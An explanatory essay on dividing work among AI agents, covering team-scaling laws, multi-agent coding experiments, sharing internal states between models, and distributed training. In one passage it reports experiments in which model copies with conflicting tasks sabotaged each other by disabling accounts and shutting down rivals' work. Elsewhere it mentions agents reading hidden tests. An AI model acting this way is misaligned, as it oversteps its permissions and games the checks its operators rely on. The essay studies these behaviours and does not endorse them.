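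These rates correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 problems, so the phased system solved about five more than the ordinary team. The rates also don't show how many problems independent agents would have solved with the same number of tokens. But the ordinary team and the phased system used the same model, so the gap must come from how the work was organised, how much computation it used, or chance. The checking team had to do the job that scores did in Park and colleagues' experiments. Copies of a model can overlook the same error, so they are weaker verifiers than a test or a proof checker, but a written mathematical argument at least gives them individual steps to check.

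## Dividing the work

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men made 48,000 pins a day by splitting the job into separate operations. He thought none of them could have made twenty a day alone. Smith attributed the difference to practice, the time people save by not switching between operations, and the machines they invent once a job is simple. AI agents get little from practice, because their weights stay fixed while they work. Dividing the work helps them mainly because each agent has less to read and keep track of, and several can work at the same time.

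This gain can be large when there is too much for one agent to read. DocSweep, a test by He and colleagues, spreads each answer over a collection of documents that no agent can read in full. Four agents that organised themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20.0%. When three agents each read a separate share and a fourth combined their findings, the group scored 93.0%. Independent agents with the same budget had a pass@n of about 17%, so the planned group reached level 3 of the equal-budget ladder. A model that could read the whole collection might not need to divide the work.

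### How much faster a group can be

Amdahl's law says that if the members of a group can do a fraction f of a job in parallel, n of them are at most 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. In the earlier example, f was 0.9.

| Members | Speedup if 95% can run in parallel | Speedup if 50% can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 1.98 |
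| No limit | 20 | 2 |

The law assumes that coordination takes no time. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that it often takes more time than any other part of the work. If every member has to coordinate with every other, a team of n has n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five people, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty.

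Brooks also explained why hiring often fails to get a late software project back on schedule. Suppose three programmers have two months left and nine person-months of work to do, and their manager hires two more. If one of the three spends a month training the newcomers, only two people make progress that month, and seven person-months remain for a team of five. They would finish after 2.4 months, instead of three without the new hires. But someone also has to divide the work again, which wastes some of the work already done and lengthens testing. These delays can cancel the small gain. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted this was an oversimplification.

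Both effects fit into one formula. Count the time that one person would need for the whole job as 1. If each link costs both of its members a fraction c of that time, the group needs

(1 − f) + f/n + c(n − 1)

This is a form of the Universal Scalability Law, which the researcher Neil Gunther proposed for computer systems. With f at 95% and c at 0.5%, ten members are 5.3 times as fast as one, and fourteen are 5.5 times as fast. Adding members beyond about fourteen slows the work down, and fifty are only 3.2 times as fast as one.

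### Effort and coordination in human groups

In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled on a rope. In pairs, each man contributed 93% of what he could pull alone. Each contributed 85% in groups of three and 49% in groups of eight. The men might have been trying less hard, or they might have pulled at slightly different moments and in different directions.

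Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the two explanations in 1974. They blindfolded participants and had each one pull alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. Coordination could not be a problem, yet people pulled only about 85% as hard when they thought several others were helping.

In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins did the same with shouting, and named the loss of effort "social loafing". In real groups of six, each student produced 36% of the sound they could make alone. Students who only believed they were shouting with five others produced 74%. Loafing therefore explains 26 of the 64 percentage points lost in real groups, and poor coordination explains the other 38. In later experiments, people loafed much less when others could identify each person's contribution.

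Bertalanič and Fortuna named their law of effective team size after Ringelmann's effect, but the law describes agents that share errors, which is a separate problem from lost effort. Agents have no obvious reason to loaf, but they may still have trouble coordinating.

### Amdahl's law with language models

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues measured how well the law fits teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write twenty short Python functions. In the highly parallel version, eighteen were independent of each other. The mixed version had a chain of ten functions, each depending on the one before, and the serial version had a chain of sixteen.

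In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. Under the law, five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one on the parallel version, 1.7 times on the mixed version and 1.2 times on the serial version. The measured speedups followed the same order but were mostly below these limits. On the parallel version, the typical speedup was 2.2, and all but the Claude teams fell reliably short of the limit. On the serial version, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

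In the second experiment, agents chose their own tasks, and the median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when the program assigned the work. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. Agents with nothing to do kept writing. One said it would "stand by and cheer them on", and in that run 45% of the replies achieved nothing.

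Fixed assignments have a different weakness, because every agent has to wait for the slowest one. In each round, the slowest agent took a median of 2.6 seconds longer than average, compared with 1.4 seconds when agents could pick up unfinished work. That difference had little effect here, but it would matter more on a job where one part can stall for an hour.

The experiments don't fully test central control, because a program that already knew every dependency assigned the work, so no leader had any planning overhead. On the other hand, the researchers reran teams that ran out of time and excluded those that never finished. All 91 reruns were of self-organising teams, so the reported figures make those teams look better than they were. Agents also decided when a function was complete, and nobody checked this before recording the time.

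In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both weaknesses. Their teams share a chart of subtasks and what each depends on. A leader approves changes to the chart, but workers can claim any task that is ready and propose new ones. The software activates only as many workers as there are tasks to do. On data analysis, debugging and extending a code library, teams of five using this method averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for teams of equals and 70% for teams whose leader assigned everything. The new method used a little over half as many tokens as the next most efficient arrangement.

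A team's results on larger jobs depend heavily on how its leader divides the work. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), two models built 50 web applications, either alone or as a lead agent with up to five helpers at once. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Sol's lead split each application among its helpers within minutes, and the median time fell from 38 minutes alone to 28 with a team. Claude Opus 5.5's lead usually wrote a plan for how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive rounds, and its median time rose from 75 to 174 minutes. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in quality was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

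### What agents tell each other

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged the messages and file operations in 1,902 runs of coding teams, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, each agent held part of a specification, and the average number of messages rose about twelvefold, from 6 with two agents to 71 with eight. Brooks's count of links rises 28-fold over the same range, from 1 to 28. Much of the growth in messages came from pairs of agents contacting each other for the first time.

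In a task with sixteen sequential steps, teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly wrote to everyone at once instead of to individuals. Brooks's count therefore overstates the number of messages when one message can serve the whole team, although every member still has to read it. Shared files work the same way. Requiring agents to coordinate through files cut output tokens by 42% for teams of eight on the specification task. On a sequential task, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule raised them by 10%.

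Dividing a job too finely can also make it fail. Teams of two and four agents each completed an eight-step invoice calculation in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten. These failures all came from the boundary between the last two steps. The tax agent had instructions to pass on an unrounded figure, and the next agent had instructions to round once at the end. The teams discussed rounding in every run but never settled how to do it. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps. Agents in the main runs could reach the hidden tests and often read them, which makes the successes less impressive but can't explain the failures.

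### Leaders and hubs

Destefanis and Aste found that telling one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator did not concentrate messages on that agent or reliably improve success. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) report in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* that teams of equals tended to beat hierarchies on questions of common sense and social reasoning.

Agents do report to the lead when it hands out the work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), workers sent their lead about 7 to 14 messages per task and sent each other fewer than one. The messages did not always help. When the workers used the model Luna, leads answered only 9% to 20% of their questions, and allowing messages lowered one team's score by 7.1 points.

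He and colleagues studied whether agents would create a leader on their own. They gave four agents hidden-profile problems from HiddenBench but allowed each to read only one message. An agent could give its allowance to another, so one agent could collect enough to read every message and become a hub.

With Qwen3.8-27B, hubs formed in about a third of the runs. Accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 49.6% for groups that could not transfer their allowances, the 18-point gain mentioned earlier. Letting the agents plan first raised accuracy to 82.2%, close to the 86.3% for groups whose hub the researchers chose. Among five other models, gpt-oss-120b formed hubs in 4.5% of runs and the rest never did. Since gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the Qwen model, size alone doesn't explain which models form hubs.

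Groups that planned first spent 67% of their tokens on coordination, with 26% going to waiting and the rest to negotiation. These figures probably don't apply to self-organisation in general. Groups that formed hubs without planning used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, and groups that could not transfer allowances used as many as 20, so the transfers added little to the total. The rules also forced some of the waiting, because they held back answers until the sixteenth step unless a hub had posted its analysis. Groups used far fewer tokens when the model wrote down their roles in advance. Those that followed its instructions used as many tokens as nine independent agents and scored 87.9% on a slightly smaller set of problems.

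The best way to divide work among agents depends on the task. Lattimer and colleagues ran the same ten agents as one group or as separate teams on a test called ProgramLab. Neither structure was better on every task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

### Whether copies cooperate smoothly

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that copies of an AI system get in each other's way less than people do, even though the copies have the same knowledge and habits.

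In its main test of coordination, groups of 10 to 80 copies spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers counted the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that the agents merged into the game. They also measured how much of the code in an agent's files other agents had written.

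Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because agents kept to their own files, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate is no evidence of a good product either.

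Copies did better at finding security flaws, where one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 software projects, discussed their work on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the directories where the researchers had told the independent agents to look, and within those directories the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The group benefited from choosing where to search, but this comparison can't show how much it gained from communicating.

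Copies also tend to choose the same part of a job, which defeats the purpose of dividing it. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic had each member of another group create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. In a test with a limited job queue, agents resubmitted their requests so often that one run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. People do something similar when they panic and rush for the same exit, but copies can make the same choice without a shared panic.

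Identical weights don't guarantee shared goals either. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested sabotaged one another, for example by disabling accounts or writing scripts that shut down a rival's work. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution.

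The researchers created that conflict on purpose, and an operator would avoid it by giving every copy compatible instructions. Separate users can easily create milder conflicts by accident. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated people whose agents had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget.

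### Firms and agent teams compared

| | Human firms and teams | Teams of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | People often try less hard when nobody can see their share | Agents keep working, but may produce pointless messages when idle |
| New members | Need training, often from busy colleagues | Start at once, but have to read about the project |
| Communication | Separate conversations multiply as the team grows | The same happens with private messages, less so with broadcasts and files |
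| Choice of task | People with different backgrounds are drawn to different work | Copies often pick the same work |
| Specialisation | Grows with experience | Comes mostly from instructions, tools and context |
| Conflict | Comes from pay, careers and loyalties | Comes from incompatible instructions |
| Authority | Managers can reward, promote and dismiss | A title in a prompt changes little, but software can enforce assignments |

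Agents' clearest advantage is that an operator doesn't have to pay or supervise them to keep them from slacking. They also avoid much of the delay that Brooks described. Lattimer and colleagues note that operators can split a working agent into several, return it to an earlier state or replay what it did. An agent split off mid-job already has the context that a new employee would need weeks to learn.

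Reading that context still costs money. In the Vals AI tests, Opus's helpers at the highest setting read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for an agent working alone. Anthropic suggests that passing context to another agent costs about as much as acting on it. If so, a long meeting before the work starts, which can save a human team months, may not be worth the money for agents that could have done the work instead.

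Firms limit communication by grouping people under managers. A hundred people who all coordinate with each other have 4,950 links between them, while ten teams of ten, connected only through their leaders, have 495. But a fact that one team knows and another needs has to pass through two leaders, and mistakes can go uncorrected at the boundary between teams, as they did between the agents in charge of tax and rounding. Operators can organise agents in the same way and would face the same problem.

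Human teams also improve as their members learn who is good at what. Lattimer and colleagues report that agents often fail to carry what they learn from one task to the next, even with a memory system. An operator can reuse a procedure that worked, as Pappu and colleagues did with their trained teams, but the agents may have to start each new project without knowing one another's strengths.

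## Sharing internal states instead of words

All the groups described so far communicated in text. To write a message, a language model has to reduce the numbers in its internal state to words, which the receiving model then turns back into numbers. Engineers can skip both steps by copying the numbers directly from one model into another. People can't do anything comparable, so this is the strongest argument that machines can pool their intelligence better than people can. Copying requires access to the internal states of both models, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out, so the published experiments use open models, most of them small.

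### How much a message could hold

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 128,000). It carries that much only if the reader had no idea which token was coming. If the reader already gave it a 50% chance, it carries one bit. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the internal state for one token at one layer is a list of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times the most a token can carry.

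Speech is slow by comparison. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) found that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second on average. At that rate, 131,072 bits would take about 56 minutes.

But 131,072 bits is a storage size, not an amount of useful information. An uncompressed photograph of a blank wall takes up as much space as one of a crowded street. The limit is stricter when the sender and receiver are copies of the same model, because a model's internal state depends only on its weights and the text it has processed. A copy could rebuild the state by reading the same text. If an agent has read a 100-token note, its states can give a copy no more information than the note itself, which is at most 1,700 bits. Sending the states saves the copy from reading the note and can save it from repeating the sender's reasoning. Only a sender with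 different weights can add knowledge that the receiver could not have worked out from the same text.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a theoretical estimate of capacity. They assume that a state of d numbers combines d independent features, each of which can be present, absent or reversed. The state can then take 3ᵈ forms, and with a vocabulary of V tokens, expressing it in text would take

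d × log 3 / log V tokens

For Qwen3-8B, d is 4,096 and the estimate is about 377 tokens. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption that a model can use every combination of features, and the calculation does not measure how many a model actually uses.

### Passing one state between agents

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, tested a very simple method. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the state of every token. To send a message from agent A to agent B:

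1. A processes its prompt as far as layer 26.
2. B processes its own prompt as far as the same layer.
3. The software replaces B's state for the last token of its prompt with A's.
4. B continues through its remaining layers and writes an answer.

In one game, agent A read a person's location, such as the Acropolis of Athens, and agent B had to name the country. In another, A read news about three companies and B had to pick one to invest in. Both agents ran Llama 3.1 8B in the results below.

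| What B received | Countries | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 54.3% |
| A text message from A | 77.0% | 85.7% |
| One internal state from A | 83.0% | 95.7% |
| A's whole prompt | 86.0% | 100% |

One state was more useful than a written message, but A's original prompt was more useful than either. The two games had only 100 and 70 questions. Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 partly by testing different layers on these same games, which favours their method.

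Ramesh and Li also had a model with 3 billion weights send its internal state to one with 8 billion on seven sets of 100 questions. This used less than a quarter of the computation of a two-agent debate and was more accurate on five sets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on arithmetic problems (64% against 75%). They did not compare it with a majority vote at an equal budget. Some of the gains over single models may also reflect better-formatted answers, since the smaller model alone scored 0% on four-option law questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

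Both models received the same question in these tests. Two copies of one model would have gained nothing from exchanging internal states, because they would have computed the same state from the same prompt.

### Passing a whole working memory

A single state is a short message. When a model reads a token, each layer also stores two lists of numbers. The model uses the first, called a key, to determine whether the token is relevant to later ones. The second, called a value, holds the information it uses from the token if so. These lists make up the key-value cache, which works as the model's memory of the text so far. In Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up 2.6 million bits per token. A document of 1,000 tokens is a few kilobytes of text, but its cache is about 330 megabytes.

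Zou and colleagues built LatentMAS, in which agents reason and communicate through their internal states and only the last agent writes text. Each agent converts its final state into the form of an input token and feeds it back in, usually 40 to 80 times. The software then passes the agent's entire cache to the next agent, which continues from there. The method needs no training, but in its basic form all the agents must be copies of one model.

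They tested it on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming, using Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights and two smaller Llama models. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence, finishing about four times as fast as a team that exchanged text and producing 70.8% fewer output tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, averaging about 1.5 percentage points higher than with text across the published Qwen3 results for this arrangement.

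The gains over a single agent were larger, but most of them came from using a team, whether it shared text or internal states. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B scored 81.1% alone, 92.3% in a text team and 93.8% in a LatentMAS team. The LatentMAS teams were also slower than a single agent on most tests. The main comparisons don't include a majority vote at an equal budget, so they show that LatentMAS makes a team faster but don't establish whether using a team is worthwhile.

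Later work has reduced how much agents send. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that transmits the memory from only one layer.

### Translating between different models

Two different models can't read each other's caches directly, but a small trained network can translate between them. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a sender model and a receiver model the same question. Their network converted the sender's cache into the receiver's format and added the result to the receiver's own cache. It also learned which layers should receive the addition. Neither model's weights changed.

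The averages below cover four multiple-choice tests. The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B and the sender, except where stated, was Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after extra training | 41.5% |
| Sender alone | 41.6% |
| Sender writes an analysis for the receiver | 42.6% |
| Receiver gets a translated cache from its own copy | 46.4% |
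| Receiver gets a translated cache from the sender | 48.0% |

The translated cache raised the receiver's accuracy by 11 points, but a cache from a copy of the receiver, which contained no new knowledge, raised it by 9.4. Most of the gain therefore came from training and additional processing, and the other model's knowledge added only about 1.5 points. The time saving was clearer. On a test of general knowledge, an answer took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds when the sender had to write its analysis. The text method had no comparable training, and the main experiments did not include a vote at an equal budget.

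Exchanging states also makes it easier to train a group together. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, which weakens the signal that training uses to trace a mistake back to its source. If agents pass numbers, training can use an error in the final answer to adjust every connection between them. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, used this to train small links between different models arranged in a loop. They report an average accuracy gain of 8.3% over other methods on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine, search and programming. The loop was also 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as those methods, and it achieved its gain despite using 34.6% to 75.6% fewer tokens.

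*Learning to Communicate* (2026) also trains a team through its caches. Accuracy rose from 50.0% with no internal reasoning steps to 76.7% with ten. The steps gave the agents more computation as well as more to exchange, so the gain may not come from the exchange alone.

In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the ideas inside the agents' internal states. A small network compresses the states of all the agents into underlying factors and identifies which agents each factor affects. Each agent then receives the factors relevant to it as extra input. In a debate about how to reach an airport, for example, speed might be a factor for two agents and luggage for only one of them.

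The paper proves that the method can separate shared factors from private ones if a reversible function produced the states from such factors and the data are varied enough. It is a further assumption that the factors in real language models correspond to thoughts. The experiment used five models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights and tested teams of three on 500 questions from each of two mathematics tests. On the harder test, MATH, the teams averaged 76.2%, compared with 63.9% for teams whose members were further trained to work together. On the easier GSM8K test, the averages were 78.8% and 76.6%. The agents still exchanged text, and the experiment did not include a majority vote using the same amount of computation. The method takes less computation to train than the rival one, but the paper reports no saving in tokens or time when the teams run.

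### Swapping in the wrong message

Better scores don't show that an agent used what another agent worked out. Additional processing might help, or almost any well-formed cache might. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving LatentMAS agents a cache from a different problem. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Right cache | Another problem's cache |
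|---|---|---|
| Facts that only the sender has | 100% | 11% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 75.2% | 74.8% |

In the first task, the sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to match one of the words to its name. The cache and text in the receiver's prompt both carried these facts perfectly. On the ordinary tests, the receiver could read the question directly, and which problem the cache came from made no detectable difference. Cheng and colleagues ruled out a benefit as large as 2.8 points, the average improvement over text that Zou and colleagues had claimed for LatentMAS in this arrangement.

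They also gave the test with private facts to a released version of Cache-to-Cache. The receiver scored about 23% whether it got the right cache or a wrong one. Fu and colleagues had trained the system on cases where both models read the same text, which may explain why it couldn't pass on facts that only one of them had.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a larger effect on harder mathematics. A LatentMAS message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points compared with no message. A message about another problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points depended on the message's content.

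In a control close to an equal-budget comparison, the receiver generated its own message with the same amount of computation. On the harder mathematics problems, the 4B model scored 6.7 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, which could be due to chance, and the 8B model scored 10 points higher. On arithmetic problems, the 4B model scored 2 points lower with the sender's message, which could also be due to chance. The harder tests had only 60 and 40 questions, so it remains unclear whether a second agent adds much.

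In other systems, receivers can depend heavily on the messages they get. In *LatBridge* (2026), replacing the message with one from another mathematics problem cut the average accuracy of Qwen receivers from 22.7% to 0.4%. This shows that the receivers used the message, but the drop doesn't measure how much a correct message helped, because a wrong one can mislead.

Text can also work better than sharing caches when facts are scattered across agents that run different models. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared text with two earlier cache methods on HiddenBench. After 15 rounds, agents using text averaged 29.2%, while those using the cache methods averaged 18.5% and 21.8%. Both cache methods were designed for models from the same family, so this was a hard test for them. Fact forwarding, a method from He and colleagues that only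 copies text, scored far higher on the same benchmark.

People can't directly read messages made of internal states, but in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), a trained program recovered invented facts from them with 99.5% accuracy.

### Why translation is possible

Two models trained separately won't necessarily put the same information in the same place. The 500th number in one model's state may be unrelated to the 500th in the other's. But the relationships between states can still match. For example, both models may place "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "teapot".

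Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, made use of this. They chose a set of reference items, a₁ to aₖ, and described every other item x by how closely its state s(x) points in the same direction as the state of each reference item:

r(x) = [cos(s(x), s(a₁)), …, cos(s(x), s(aₖ))]

Each entry is the cosine of the angle between two states. If one model's states are a rotated and rescaled version of another's, the angles are the same, so both models give x the same description. Moschella and colleagues could join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training if both had learned to use these descriptions.

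Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models trained on different data should develop more similar representations as they improve, because they are all learning about the same world. They found that better language models organised their representations more like those of vision models. However, the similarity reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and they said it was unclear whether this meant strong agreement or major differences. Language models may also resemble one another because they learn from much of the same text.

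Experiments with caches support a limited version of the hypothesis. When Fu and colleagues translated the cache of a 4-billion-weight model for one with 0.6 billion, the result covered only part of the range of states that the smaller model normally uses, but stayed within it. In *LatentPort* (2026), a 9-billion-weight model could reuse parts of a related 4-billion-weight model's memory surprisingly well without translation. Differences in design can make sharing harder. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) notes that some newer models keep a running summary of the text instead of a separate entry for each token, so a translator that works token by token can't produce it.

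Ramesh and Li passed single states between Qwen, Gemma and Llama models without translating them, often with good results. They suggested convergence as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that the receiver lost only one of its own states and could still rely on the rest. The transfer sometimes hurt performance. Gemma-2-2B scored 83% on a biography-writing test by itself, but 73% after receiving a state from a small Qwen model.

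If models do converge, translating between their internal states will become easier, but, as with copies of the same model, sharing those states will help less unless the models have different information.

### Joining human brains

Sotala and Valpola's paper *Coalescing Minds* (2012) considers what it would take to connect people in a similar way. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that links the two halves of the brain. Each half can then act partly on its own. Sotala and Valpola imagine the reverse operation, joining two brains until they work as one.

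They suggest doing this with an exocortex, an artificial extension that would work with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other. Two people could then connect through their extensions. A weak connection might only improve communication, while a strong one might merge the two minds. People might also copy and share memories without merging permanently.

One objection to connecting brains directly is that they have no common code. Each brain develops through its own experiences, so the pattern of activity that represents a dog in one person means nothing in another person's brain. Two connected brains might not need a common code at first, because they might learn to use each other's signals as parts of a single brain do. Cache-to-Cache shows that training can find a translation between two different networks. But that training used 500,000 examples and had access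 to every number in both models, and no existing implant gives anything like that access to a brain. Copies of a language model avoid the problem because they share a code from the start.

Experiments with people have achieved far less. In 2014 Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" between people in India and France by recording one person's brain activity and stimulating another's brain. The connection carried about two bits a minute, over a thousand times slower than speech.

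BrainNet, which Jiang and colleagues described in 2019, connected three people playing a game similar to Tetris. Two of them could see the whole screen and decided whether the falling block should turn. Each answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights flashing at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. If the answer was yes, a magnetic pulse made the third person see a flash of light. That person could not see where the block would land, but used both answers to decide whether to turn it. The other two could then correct the decision. They sent only yes-or-no answers, which they could have conveyed faster by nodding. Five groups made the right decision 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. When the experimenters made one sender's signals unreliable, the third person learned to rely on the more accurate sender.

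### When an exchange makes one mind

LatentMAS agents are separate by the standard of the two halves of a brain, which constantly exchange signals in both directions while both are still working. Each agent sends its memory only once, in one direction, after it has finished.

An agent that receives another's cache continues from everything the sender processed. Zou and colleagues prove that when the agents are copies, receiving a cache has the same effect as processing the sender's inputs and internal reasoning steps directly. Their planner, critic, refiner and solver are therefore hard to distinguish from one model that follows four instructions in turn. If the sender moves on to a different task after the transfer, the two copies share only what the sender processed before it. This is close to Kurzweil's picture of machines that join and separate at will.

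The trained loop of models in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* resembles a single mind in another way. Training adjusts the links between the models together to produce one answer, and the models exchange only internal states until the final round. But each model keeps its original weights and would work on its own without the links.

Researchers don't agree on when closely connected agents become one mind, but whether they are counted as one system or several affects how to judge them. If they are one system, it should be expected to beat its individual parts, just as a whole brain would outperform one of its halves. It is more useful to compare the system with a single model that uses the same amount of computation. Closer connections also make the agents less independent, since an agent that continues from another's memory takes on its mistakes along with its insights.

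## Sharing what has been learned

An agent that receives another's internal states can use them only while they stay in its context. Its weights have to change for it to keep what it has learned permanently. Several copies of an agent can train at the same time on different data, and engineers can then combine what they learned into one set of weights. Hinton's argument for digital intelligence is based on this ability. How well it works depends largely on how long the copies train separately before engineers combine them.

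### Averaging after every step

A model learns in small steps. At each step, the training software computes a gradient, a list showing how quickly the model's error would rise if each weight increased. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. To spread the work, engineers put a copy of the model on each of several machines, along with a share of the data. If machine k has nₖ of the n examples and computes the gradient gₖ, every machine makes the same update:

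new weights = w − η × Σ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here w is the current weights and η is the step size. The weighted average of the gradients equals the gradient over all n examples, so the result is the same as if one machine had processed them all. The copies stay identical, so they are one learner spread over many machines.

But the machines have to exchange a number for every weight at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights in this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

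McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on phones, which have slow connections and hold private data. In their method, federated averaging, each phone takes many steps on its own data and sends back only the result. A server then averages the weights wₖ that the phones ended with:

new weights = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

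If each phone takes only one training step on all of its data, federated averaging is the same as averaging gradients. With more steps, the phones' models diverge between averages, but the phones need to communicate less often. In the experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging gradients.

### Two copies and two taxi rides

Suppose a model predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a single weight, w. Two copies start at w = 5. Copy A learns from a 1 km ride that cost $4, and copy B from a 3 km ride that cost $30. Each copy adjusts w to reduce its squared error, with η set to 0.01.

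Copy A's gradient is 2 × 1 × (5 − 4) = 2, so its weight moves to 4.98. Copy B's is 2 × 3 × (15 − 30) = −90, so its weight moves to 5.90. The average is 5.44, the same weight one model would reach after a step on both rides. If the copies keep training, the final weight depends on how often they average their weights.

| How the copies learn | Final weight | Total squared error on both rides |
|---|---|---|
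| Copy A alone | 4 | 324 |
| Copy B alone | 10 | 36 |
| Average after every step | 9.4 | 32.4 |
| Average after every ten steps | 8.95 | 34.4 |
| Average once, after both finish | 7 | 90 |

Averaging after every step finds the best weight for the two rides, and averaging after every ten steps comes close. Averaging once at the end does worse than copy B alone, because it counts both copies equally even though B's longer ride provides more information about the price per kilometre.

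### Synchronising rarely

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how rarely copies of a language model can synchronise during training. Eight workers each trained a copy of a 150-million-weight model on a different part of the data. After every 500 steps, the software averaged the workers' changes and updated the shared model. The updates used momentum, so each one also continued partly in the direction of earlier ones. The workers then started again from the updated model.

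DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for workers that used the same data and computation but averaged their gradients after every step. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better, so communicating 500 times less often did no harm in this test. Workers whose data covered different subjects also ended up about as good as workers with random samples.

However, a single worker that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72. Eight copies training for a day thus learned less than one copy would have in eight days, because the single copy can build each step on all the earlier ones. Adding workers also stopped helping, as sixteen reached 14.91 and sixty-four reached 14.96.

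Epoch AI reports that in later experiments, going from one group of machines to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the computation by a third. It extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation to match a central data centre. In late 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models.

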